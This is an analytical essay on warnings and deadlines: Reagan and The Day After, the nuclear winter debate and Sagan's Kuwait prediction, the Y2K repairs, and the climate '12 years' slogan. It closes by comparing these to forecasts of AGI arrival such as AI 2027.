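Reagan saw *The Day After* on 10 October, more than a month before the public did. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". In the next part of the entry, which gets less attention, he concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", although a deterrent was already his policy.

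On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan described *The Day After* as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" as an argument for continuing what he was doing. Secretary of State George Shultz went on ABC straight after it ended, agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and said this view had been the basis of American policy for decades. Hänni (2016) argues in *A chance for a propaganda coup?* that the administration and its conservative allies succeeded in moving the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to how to prevent one, where their case was stronger.

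The claim that the film helped to end the arms race relies on what Reagan did later. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, "including the impact of watching The Day After", led to a stark reversal in his rhetoric and policy. Reagan did become more conciliatory. He gave a much friendlier speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles, including the ones he had sent to Europe.

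Part of the supposed reversal came before the film. Wittner points out in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Reagan said publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In March 1983, Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. He also had other reasons to think about nuclear war that autumn. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in early November Soviet forces nearly mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for a real attack.

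Reagan's entry for 18 November contains two more rival explanations. He wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them, and he described a briefing that day on American plans for nuclear war as "most sobering".

Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy, since he went ahead with the missiles in Europe. The director, Nicholas Meyer, has confirmed that Reagan never sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in his later arms talks, despite a well-known story that he did. The treaty came four years after the broadcast and needed a Soviet leader willing to sign it, and Gorbachev didn't take office until 1985.

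I think the diary supports a smaller claim, that The Day After moved Reagan, who already hated nuclear weapons, and made the subject more vivid to him. The film had no comparable effect on the opinions of the 100 million people who watched it later. Vice President Vance's response to AI 2027 was similar, except that the film clearly upset Reagan, while Vance's remarks don't show that the scenario upset him. Both men fitted what they had seen or read into policies they already favoured.

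### From burning cities to cold summers

The astronomer Carl Sagan joined the panel that ABC broadcast after the film and told viewers that a real war would be worse. He and four colleagues had just calculated that smoke from burning cities could chill much of the planet.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) describes how soot from a nuclear war could reach the stratosphere. A nuclear explosion gives off intense heat, which sets fire to buildings kilometres away, and its blast wave starts more fires in the rubble. If there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain usually washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which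 can lift it higher.

Less sunlight then reaches the ground. If the smoke only absorbs light, the share that gets through is e^(−τ), where τ (the optical depth) measures how much smoke is overhead:

| Optical depth | Sunlight reaching the ground |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 2% |

The first smoke blocks most of the sunlight. Doubling the smoke's optical depth from 1 to 2 blocks another 23% of the sunlight, but doubling it from 4 to 8 blocks less than another 2%, because hardly any is left to block. Land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall declines, so crops can fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

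Sagan's group estimated that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures inland could fall to between −15°C and −25°C, even in summer. (A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT.)

### Sagan goes public

Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, on 30 October 1983. A public conference in Washington began the next day. The scientific paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, almost eight weeks later.

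About a hundred scientists had examined the work at a private meeting in April, and *Science* sent the paper to referees as usual. But most scientists heard about the theory from the press before they could read the calculations. Sagan soon suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that a climatic catastrophe might begin at around 500 to 2,000 warheads, and argued for cutting the arsenals below that level. The threshold was a rough guess based on an uncertain calculation.

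Sagan had a case for speaking early, since the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads and relations were terrible. If he was right, waiting risked harm that no later correction could undo. But speaking early made criticism of the science hard to separate from criticism of his politics. Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the physicist Edward Teller called him a "propagandizer". Teller didn't deny that a war might cool the climate, but he said there was too much uncertainty to know. He had an interest of his own, because his laboratory at Livermore designed nuclear weapons. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel, who was harder to dismiss on those grounds, complained in *Nature* in 1986 that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

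### Nuclear autumn

The first nuclear winter calculations treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or coastline. They left out the oceans, which hold a lot of heat and warm the land near them. They also spread the smoke evenly, although real smoke would have gaps and rain would remove some of it.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published a three-dimensional model that included these things. It produced much milder cooling, closer to the difference between summer and autumn than to a deep freeze, and people began to talk of "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider thought the most apocalyptic outcomes were now extremely unlikely. They also found no clear threshold of the kind Sagan had proposed.

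The milder cooling could still do harm, because a few weeks of cold at the wrong time can ruin a rice harvest. An international study of the same period warned that famine could kill more people than the explosions. Ross writes that 1980s research weakened the most extreme predictions but supported the general idea that a war between the superpowers would be a climatic catastrophe.

### Did it change any leader's mind?

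Both Reagan and Gorbachev appear to have taken nuclear winter seriously. In a February 1985 interview with the New York Times, Reagan mentioned the summer of 1816, when a volcanic eruption had brought snow to temperate countries, and asked what a nuclear war would do if one volcano could do that. Gorbachev said in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

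Both statements show that the two leaders knew of the theory, but not how it affected their decisions. In a March 1985 report to Congress, Reagan's Defense Department accepted that nuclear winter might be a real danger and treated it as a further reason for deterrence and the missile shield. The administration had responded to *The Day After* in the same way. Gorbachev spoke years after the main treaties, when he had no reason to play down the role of conscience and science. He had also inherited an economy that could barely support the arms race, and he had seen the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Nuclear winter may have given him another argument for arms reductions that he had several reasons to seek.

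### The smoke over Kuwait

Nobody could disprove Sagan's nuclear winter prediction without a nuclear war, but in January 1991 he made a related prediction that could be disproved within months. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and was threatening to set fire to its oil wells. Sagan warned that if it did, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia, and he compared the possible result to the cold summer of 1816. In a television debate, the physicist Fred Singer replied that the smoke would stay low and rain would soon wash it out.

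Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, and firefighters capped the last one on 6 November. At noon the sky over parts of the Gulf was black, and temperatures there dropped by several degrees. But very little smoke reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests were fine. Singer had been much closer to the truth. Sagan listed his prediction among his own mistakes in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

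How much this should count against nuclear winter depends on which step failed. The oil wells burned as hundreds of separate fires spread over a desert, and they never merged into a firestorm. Their smoke also contained a lot of salt from underground water, which helped clouds form and rain wash the smoke out. A burning city would be different in both ways. The fires did show that a huge amount of smoke is not enough by itself, and that Sagan had assumed too readily that it would rise.

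In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere and kept rising for about two months as sunlight warmed the soot. It stayed there for more than half a year. The amount was tiny compared with what nuclear winter models assume, but sunlight lifted the smoke as those models predict.

Critics did cite the Kuwait mistake, including the novelist Michael Crichton in a 2003 lecture on how politics corrupts science. It is less clear that the mistake damaged trust in the original theory, because interest had already collapsed for another reason. Ross attributes the lull of nearly two decades to the end of the Cold War and the arms treaties, which made a large nuclear war seem unlikely. defensehub's *Reevaluating the Unthinkable* summarises a 2024 Johns Hopkins University study, which found that the American government's interest has collapsed since the 1980s even though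 the danger remains plausible. The Soviet Union broke up seven weeks after the last Kuwaiti fire went out, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Nobody seems to have surveyed scientists or officials before and after the fires.

The prediction clearly hurt Sagan's own credibility. An opponent can describe the Kuwait failure in a sentence, but explaining why it doesn't settle the question of nuclear winter takes a paragraph about salt and firestorms.

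### The dispute today

Research revived in 2007, when several of the scientists from the 1980s began to study smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. They found that even these wars might cool the climate enough to damage harvests around the world. They also calculated that a war between Russia and the United States, with today's smaller arsenals, could cool the planet at least as much as the last ice age did.

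Scientists at the American weapons laboratories have published much milder estimates. According to Ross, scientists divide largely by employer, with universities and civilian agencies on one side and the laboratories on the other. He is more sympathetic to the universities but accepts that neither side has been politically neutral.

The National Academies' committee reviewed the evidence in 2025 at the request of Congress and didn't say which side was right. Existing studies largely agree that enough soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but they disagree about how much would get there. The committee found that scientists know too little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how fires would spread through rubble, and how much of the soot would wash out in rain.

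Such uncertainties multiply. Suppose the amount of soot in the stratosphere is the product of the number of cities hit, the area burned in each, the fuel per square kilometre, the share of the fuel that becomes soot, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If all five are half what a researcher assumed, the amount of soot is one thirty-second of the estimate, and if all five are double, it is 32 times the estimate.

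The National Academies also criticised older studies for assuming that wars would involve tens of thousands of warheads, or that countries would use their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. Its largest proposed scenario has 2,000 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own, and it recommended that different teams run their models on the same scenarios to find out why they disagree. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. It may be able to narrow the range, but no one can test by experiment how high the smoke from a burning modern city would rise.

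## The year-2000 computer bug and climate deadlines

Programmers could test for the year-2000 bug by setting a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000, whereas nobody can test nuclear winter without burning cities. The calendar fixed the date of the bug, and no government could postpone it. By contrast, the "12 years" that climate campaigners began to count down in October 2018 came from scientists' estimate of when the world would reach a limit on global warming that governments had chosen.

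### Two missing digits

Computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. They expected companies to replace the programs before this caused trouble, as the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Many companies kept the old programs, and others went on writing new ones with two-digit years.

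Suppose a pension program calculates ages by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from those of the current year. In 1999, it gets 99 − 30 = 69 for somebody born in 1930. A year later it gets 00 − 30 = −30, and might stop the pension, crash or print nonsense. Some faults appeared years before 2000, because a program that handles five-year loans has to work with dates in 2000 by 1995.

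Programmers could fix this by storing four digits. They could also use a cheaper method called windowing, which treats every two-digit year below a chosen "pivot" as part of the 2000s. With a pivot of 20, the program reads 00 as 2000 and 30 as 1930, and correctly calculates the pensioner's age as 70. But in 2020 it reads 20 as 1920, and two systems that exchange dates can read the same year differently if their pivots differ.

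### From warnings to laws

The American government took the bug, often called Y2K, seriously several years before 2000. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of it in 1996 and urged President Clinton to put somebody in charge, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. In February 1997 the White House budget office estimated that repairing federal systems would cost $2.3 billion. Nextgov's *Year 2000 solutions are fighting time and money* (1997) contrasted this with the consultancy Gartner's widely cited estimate of $30 billion, and reported that members of Congress doubted the official figure.

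The Senate voted unanimously in April 1998 to create the special committee. Everyone knew when the problem would arrive, but the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that June that he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or would trigger a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

The committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, which helped move the problem from technical staff to top managers. Clinton's Council on Year 2000 Conversion set up more than 20 working groups with industry. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds and passed two laws. The first, in October 1998, encouraged companies to share information by limiting their liability for what they disclosed in good faith about their readiness. The second, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits over failures.

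The British government set up a body called Action 2000 to get businesses to prepare for the year-2000 bug. Some analysts believed Britain spent about as much per person as the United States did.

The estimated cost of repairing American federal systems had risen to $8.7 billion by May 1999, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, a report from GAO, Congress's investigative agency. The final figure was about $8.3 billion, 3.6 times the budget office's first estimate but little more than a quarter of Gartner's. The Commerce Department estimated that the whole country had spent about $100 billion. Private estimates for the United States ranged from $134 billion to $225 billion, and a Newsweek journalist put the world total at $500 billion.

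### What broke

Hundreds of systems failed around the new year, but people fixed most of them quickly. A ground station for American spy satellites stopped working properly. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. A court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999, and a pump failure left 8,900 people in the far east of Russia without heating.

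The Senate committee collected these cases from news services and other sources it considered reliable, but could not verify each one or show that the bug had caused it. Official reports were less complete. Britain and 31 other countries told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although news services had reported plenty in those countries. Companies also had no reason to disclose faults they could fix quietly.

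Repairs for the year-2000 bug caused some of the damage. New software filled Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors, and the phone company had to reprint part of it. A chain of 38 department stores in the Pacific Northwest partly blamed its bankruptcy on unexpected repair costs.

None of this looked like the disaster people had feared, and many later remembered the bug as a hoax, or as a way for consultants to frighten clients into paying.

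### Did the repairs work?

The Senate committee concluded that the effort had been justified, though it was partly judging its own work. Its best argument was that people had to decide before they knew which systems were safe, because by the time anyone could be sure, it would have been too late to fix the unsafe ones.

The committee was not surprised that the United States had avoided serious trouble, but it was somewhat surprised that countries that had prepared less had avoided it too. The market-research firm IDC estimated that the world spent $320 billion on the bug, including $134 billion in the United States, which had about a quarter of the world's computer assets. On those rough figures, the United States spent more than twice as much relative to its computer assets as the rest of the world did, with no obvious difference in the result.

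That suggests some American spending was unnecessary, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. American systems were more interconnected, so they were harder to fix. Countries that started late could use tools and lessons that others had already paid for, and international companies repaired their own systems abroad. Outsiders also knew little about how heavily other countries' power grids and telephone networks relied on computers. Where repairs were unfinished, staff switched to manual operation or stood by to deal with faults. Many organisations set their clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

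Firms that skipped a particular repair provide cleaner evidence. Shops that hadn't installed a free update to their payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that hadn't updated its accounting program couldn't open its accounts. In government buildings in Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades. The fault was therefore real, and repairing it prevented trouble. These failures were mostly a nuisance, but they don't show what would have happened if a large bank had made no repairs, since large banks repaired their systems extensively.

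The strongest evidence that experts overstated part of the danger comes from chips built into machines such as pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, or about 10 failures per million chips instead of 20,000 or more. Repairs can't explain the gap, since the tests measured how often the chips themselves would fail.

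Both explanations are partly right. Business software did need fixing, but the more frightening stories about machines stopping everywhere relied on a failure rate that was thousands of times too high. Most of the money had been spent before anyone had a more accurate figure.

### Self-defeating and false predictions

A self-defeating prediction fails because people acted on it. If programmers repair their systems after a warning, the disaster doesn't happen, and the prediction looks the same from outside as one that was wrong from the start:

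| | If people repair the systems | If people do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | little happens | serious failures |
| The danger was invented | little happens | little happens |

After a large repair effort, a quiet new year is almost no evidence either way. Take somebody who thinks it equally likely that the danger is real or invented. Suppose that, after the repairs, the chance of a quiet new year is 95% if the danger was real and 99% if it wasn't. When the new year turns out to be quiet, their belief in the danger should fall only from 50% to 49%. If nobody had repaired anything, and a real danger would have left only a 20% chance of a quiet new year, the same result should cut their belief to 17%. (All these percentages are invented.)

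The useful evidence is in the right-hand column, but few people end up there when a warning is persuasive. This is unfair to people who prevent disasters, because their success removes the proof that they were needed. It also helps people whose warnings were false, because they can claim that the warnings worked.

Researchers can avoid the problem if they know how the danger is supposed to work. They can test an unrepaired system, as they did with the chips, or look for people who ignored the warning. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down during a Y2K test three days before the new year. The city learned more about its own risk from that test than it could have from an uneventful New Year's Eve after the repairs.

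A warning can also help to cause the harm it predicts. A rural bank in the Philippines declared a holiday to stop customers from withdrawing huge amounts of cash. Such withdrawals can leave a bank without cash even if its computers work perfectly. The Senate committee credited Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, with helping to prevent similar behaviour in America by reassuring investors that companies were well prepared.

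### How a temperature became "12 years"

The climate deadline began with a decision about how much warming to accept. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous". From the mid-1990s, policymakers increasingly treated 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures as the limit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5°C as a more ambitious goal, and governments asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to report on it.

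The IPCC published its report on 8 October 2018. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". The Washington Post said the world had "barely 10 years to get climate change under control", according to Carbon Brief's *Scientists urge deep rapid change to limit warming* (2018). Other outlets led with the scale of the changes needed or the forecast of 3°C of warming. But the University of Oxford later credited the "twelve years" coverage with bringing the report to public attention.

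The year 2030 appears in two of the report's main findings, and they mean different things. In the summary of the *Special Report*, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) wrote that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. They also wrote that in models that keep warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. (At net zero, people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add.)

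In the first finding, 2030 is the early end of a range. People had caused about 1°C of warming by 2017, and temperatures were rising by about 0.2°C a decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.5°C would take about 25 years, until the early 2040s. Warming would reach 1.5°C in 2030 if it were already 1.2°C and rising by 0.25°C a decade, because the remaining 0.3°C would then take 12 years. Both numbers were within the range of uncertainty, as the physicist Myles Allen (2019), one of the report's lead authors, explained in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*.

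### The carbon budget

The second finding depends on the fact that carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so peak warming depends mainly on the total that people emit before they reach net zero. Scientists call the amount still available for a given temperature limit the carbon budget. At the end of 2017, the world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. Dividing the report's budgets by that figure gives these dates:

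| How scientists measure temperature | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | When it runs out at 2017 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air everywhere | 66% | 420 | end of 2027 |
| Air everywhere | 50% | 580 | late 2031 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 66% | 570 | mid-2031 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 50% | 770 | early 2036 |

Someone could get a deadline of 2027 or 2036 from the same report by choosing a different row. The uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because any of these budgets could be 400 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how strongly the climate responds to emissions. For the second row, the deadline could fall anywhere from 2022 to 2041.

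The sums also show why "12 years to act" is a bad summary. If the world had kept emitting at the same rate for 12 years and only then started cutting, it would have released 504 billion tonnes, which is more than the first row's budget and would leave less than two years' worth of the second's. If emissions instead declined in a straight line to zero, each budget would last twice as long, and the second row's would run out in 2045.

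Allen thought both readings of the slogan were misleading. The report did not predict that chaos would begin in 2030, and the emissions pathways required countries to act immediately, with no guarantee of success. He supported the school strikes, but a colleague's 11-year-old had come home in tears after hearing that civilisation might not last long enough for her to have children. He also wondered what today's protesters would think in 2030, when another quarter of a degree of warming would not feel like Armageddon to most of them.

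The slogan still had some basis in the report. Allen, Babiker and colleagues wrote that the world could avoid passing 1.5°C, and having to bring temperatures back down later, only if emissions began to fall "well before 2030". A campaigner who said emissions had to fall by about half within 12 years would have been close to the text.

### The case against deadlines

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argued that the slogan could do lasting damage. They accepted that time is easier to grasp than a temperature or a quantity of gas, but thought that politicians facing a deadline are likely to look for more time instead of cutting emissions faster.

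Politicians could gain more time by letting temperatures pass 1.5°C for a while and promising to remove carbon dioxide later. They could also turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for instance with particles sprayed into the stratosphere. This could hold temperatures down while emissions continued, so the world would appear to have met the deadline. Asayama and colleagues call this borrowed time, because somebody would still have to remove the carbon dioxide. Organisations that rolled back their computers' clocks in 1999 did much the same thing.

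They also worried that declaring an emergency might help governments justify authoritarian measures. A deadline makes it tempting to judge policies only by whether they meet the target, and to neglect fairness. It also suggests that catastrophe will come suddenly once the date passes, although most climate damage is more likely to come gradually or in bursts. They feared that if 2030 came without a catastrophe, people might stop believing climate scientists, so they wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan publicly, even if doing so made the panel look political.

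Most of these harms are possibilities that Asayama and colleagues inferred rather than measured. Research on false alarms gives some support to their worry about trust, but it comes mainly from weather warnings and its results are mixed. National Review was already criticising climate campaigners over deadlines that same October, well before 2030. It accused them of publishing predictions of catastrophe and said that when this failed, "they change the deadline and try again" (quoted in The Weekly Sift's *The Media is Failing Us on Climate Change*, 2018).

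### What the deadline mobilised

Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, replied that climate negotiations and protest movements were already organised around a temperature target, and asked why anyone should work against that. Once people accept a temperature limit, they will want to know how soon they will reach it, so it is hard to rule out countdowns while keeping the target.

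Asayama and colleagues themselves listed what had followed the report within a few months, including school strikes around the world, the Extinction Rebellion protests, the proposed Green New Deal in the United States and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. But some of this had other causes. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, before the report came out.

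In June 2019 Britain also passed a law requiring net zero emissions by 2050, a date that matches the report's pathways rather than the 12-year slogan. Campaigners' talk of 12 years may have made the law easier to pass, but its deadline was three decades away, which left most of the work to later governments.

### Experiments on climate deadlines

A news article about the 12-year deadline did not discourage readers in an experiment with more than 1,000 online participants, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. Compared with a control group, people who read it saw climate change as a bigger threat, were more likely to think that they and others could do something about it, and gave more support to making it a government priority. Another group, who read an article rejecting the idea of a deadline, also felt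 more able to help but did not become more supportive of political action.

This result counts against the claim that deadlines make people give up. The experiment can't test Asayama and colleagues' main worry, which is about what happens when the deadline passes. It also compared a deadline with either no deadline or a rebuttal, so it doesn't show whether 2030 works better than 2050.

The wording of a date may also matter. King's College London's *Why messaging matters with crises on the horizon* reported that "water shortages within 20 years" felt more urgent to people than "water shortages by 2046", although the two mean the same thing. In a test with a real article, the wording that gave the time left had a 25% higher engagement rate (for example, 5% instead of 4%), according to London Business School. People were also more likely to donate to protect an endangered species when they read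 how long it had left.

This may help explain why "12 years" caught on. But unlike a calendar year, a count of years goes out of date, so someone who repeated the slogan in 2022 had moved the deadline to 2034, perhaps without noticing.

Despite years of such coverage, a survey of 100 British members of parliament and the public found that both groups overestimated how much time was left for climate action, AlphaGalileo reported in *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action, study finds*.

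### When a climate deadline passes

At least one earlier deadline has passed. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They warned that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) pointed out that time was up and asked, "Now what?" Emissions fell that year because of the pandemic, then rose again.

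Climate negotiators did not give up, and the IPCC kept publishing pathways to 1.5°C. Its 2022 report described a pathway in which emissions peak before 2025 and carbon dioxide emissions fall to 48% below their 2019 level by 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. The 2030 target had hardly become easier, although a sceptic could call this changing the deadline and trying again. Halving emissions over 12 years requires cuts of about 5.6% a year. With emissions in 2022 back near their 2019 level, a 48% cut in the remaining eight years would require cuts of about 7.8% a year. Delay had made the necessary cuts steeper rather than causing a catastrophe on a particular day.

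The 1.5°C limit itself has no clear moment of failure. In *Why 1.5° C Matters*, Allen (2023) told his audience to expect talk of the goal being "on life support", and asked how this made sense when temperatures had been close to 1.9°C above pre-industrial levels that September. Most of the main temperature records put the average for 2024 above 1.5°C. Neither event broke the limit, because the limit applies to long-term warming, and natural changes in the oceans can push a single year above or below the trend. Scientists may not be sure that the world has crossed the limit until some years afterwards.

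That makes a dramatic false alarm less likely, but it also makes the deadline less effective at forcing action. On the day the IPCC's 2018 report came out, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt wrote that tractable challenges seemed more motivating to him than impossible ones. If so, a limit that is slipping out of reach may motivate people less each year, even though every tenth of a degree still matters.

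### Known, chosen and estimated dates

The year-2000 bug and the climate deadline differ mainly in where their dates came from:

| Kind of date | Examples | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 January 2000 | nothing |
| Chosen | halving emissions by 2030; superintelligence in *AI 2040* | people agreeing on a different goal |
| Estimated | 1.5°C of warming around 2040; the arrival of AGI | new evidence, or people changing what they do |

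A known date makes planning much easier. Large software projects usually run late, and the Senate committee thought it significant that Y2K had forced computer departments to keep to strict timetables. Some Unix computers face a similar problem in 2038, when their internal timers run out, and programmers can already work backwards from that date. But people can know when a problem will occur without knowing how much damage to expect, as the forecasts about chips showed.

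Climate deadlines combine a political choice with scientific estimates. Governments chose the 1.5°C limit, and scientists estimated when warming would reach it and how fast emissions would have to fall to stay below it. When campaigners shortened this to "12 years" left, listeners could easily take it for a date set by nature, like that of an eclipse.

The arrival date of AGI is an estimate, and a much less certain one than the date when warming will reach 1.5°C. Climate scientists can measure how warm the planet is and how fast it is warming, and people can agree on what half a degree means. AI forecasters disagree about how to measure progress, how fast to expect it and what would count as AGI. The title *AI 2027* doesn't show this uncertainty, because a year looks the same whether someone read it off a calendar, chose it or estimated it.

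People can also affect when AGI arrives, so a late arrival won't by itself show that forecasters were wrong. The IPCC partly avoided this problem by saying when warming would reach 1.5°C if it continued at the current rate. If countries cut emissions and warming slows, that estimate will not have been wrong. Since August 2026, the AI 2027 team's forecasts have similarly assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development.
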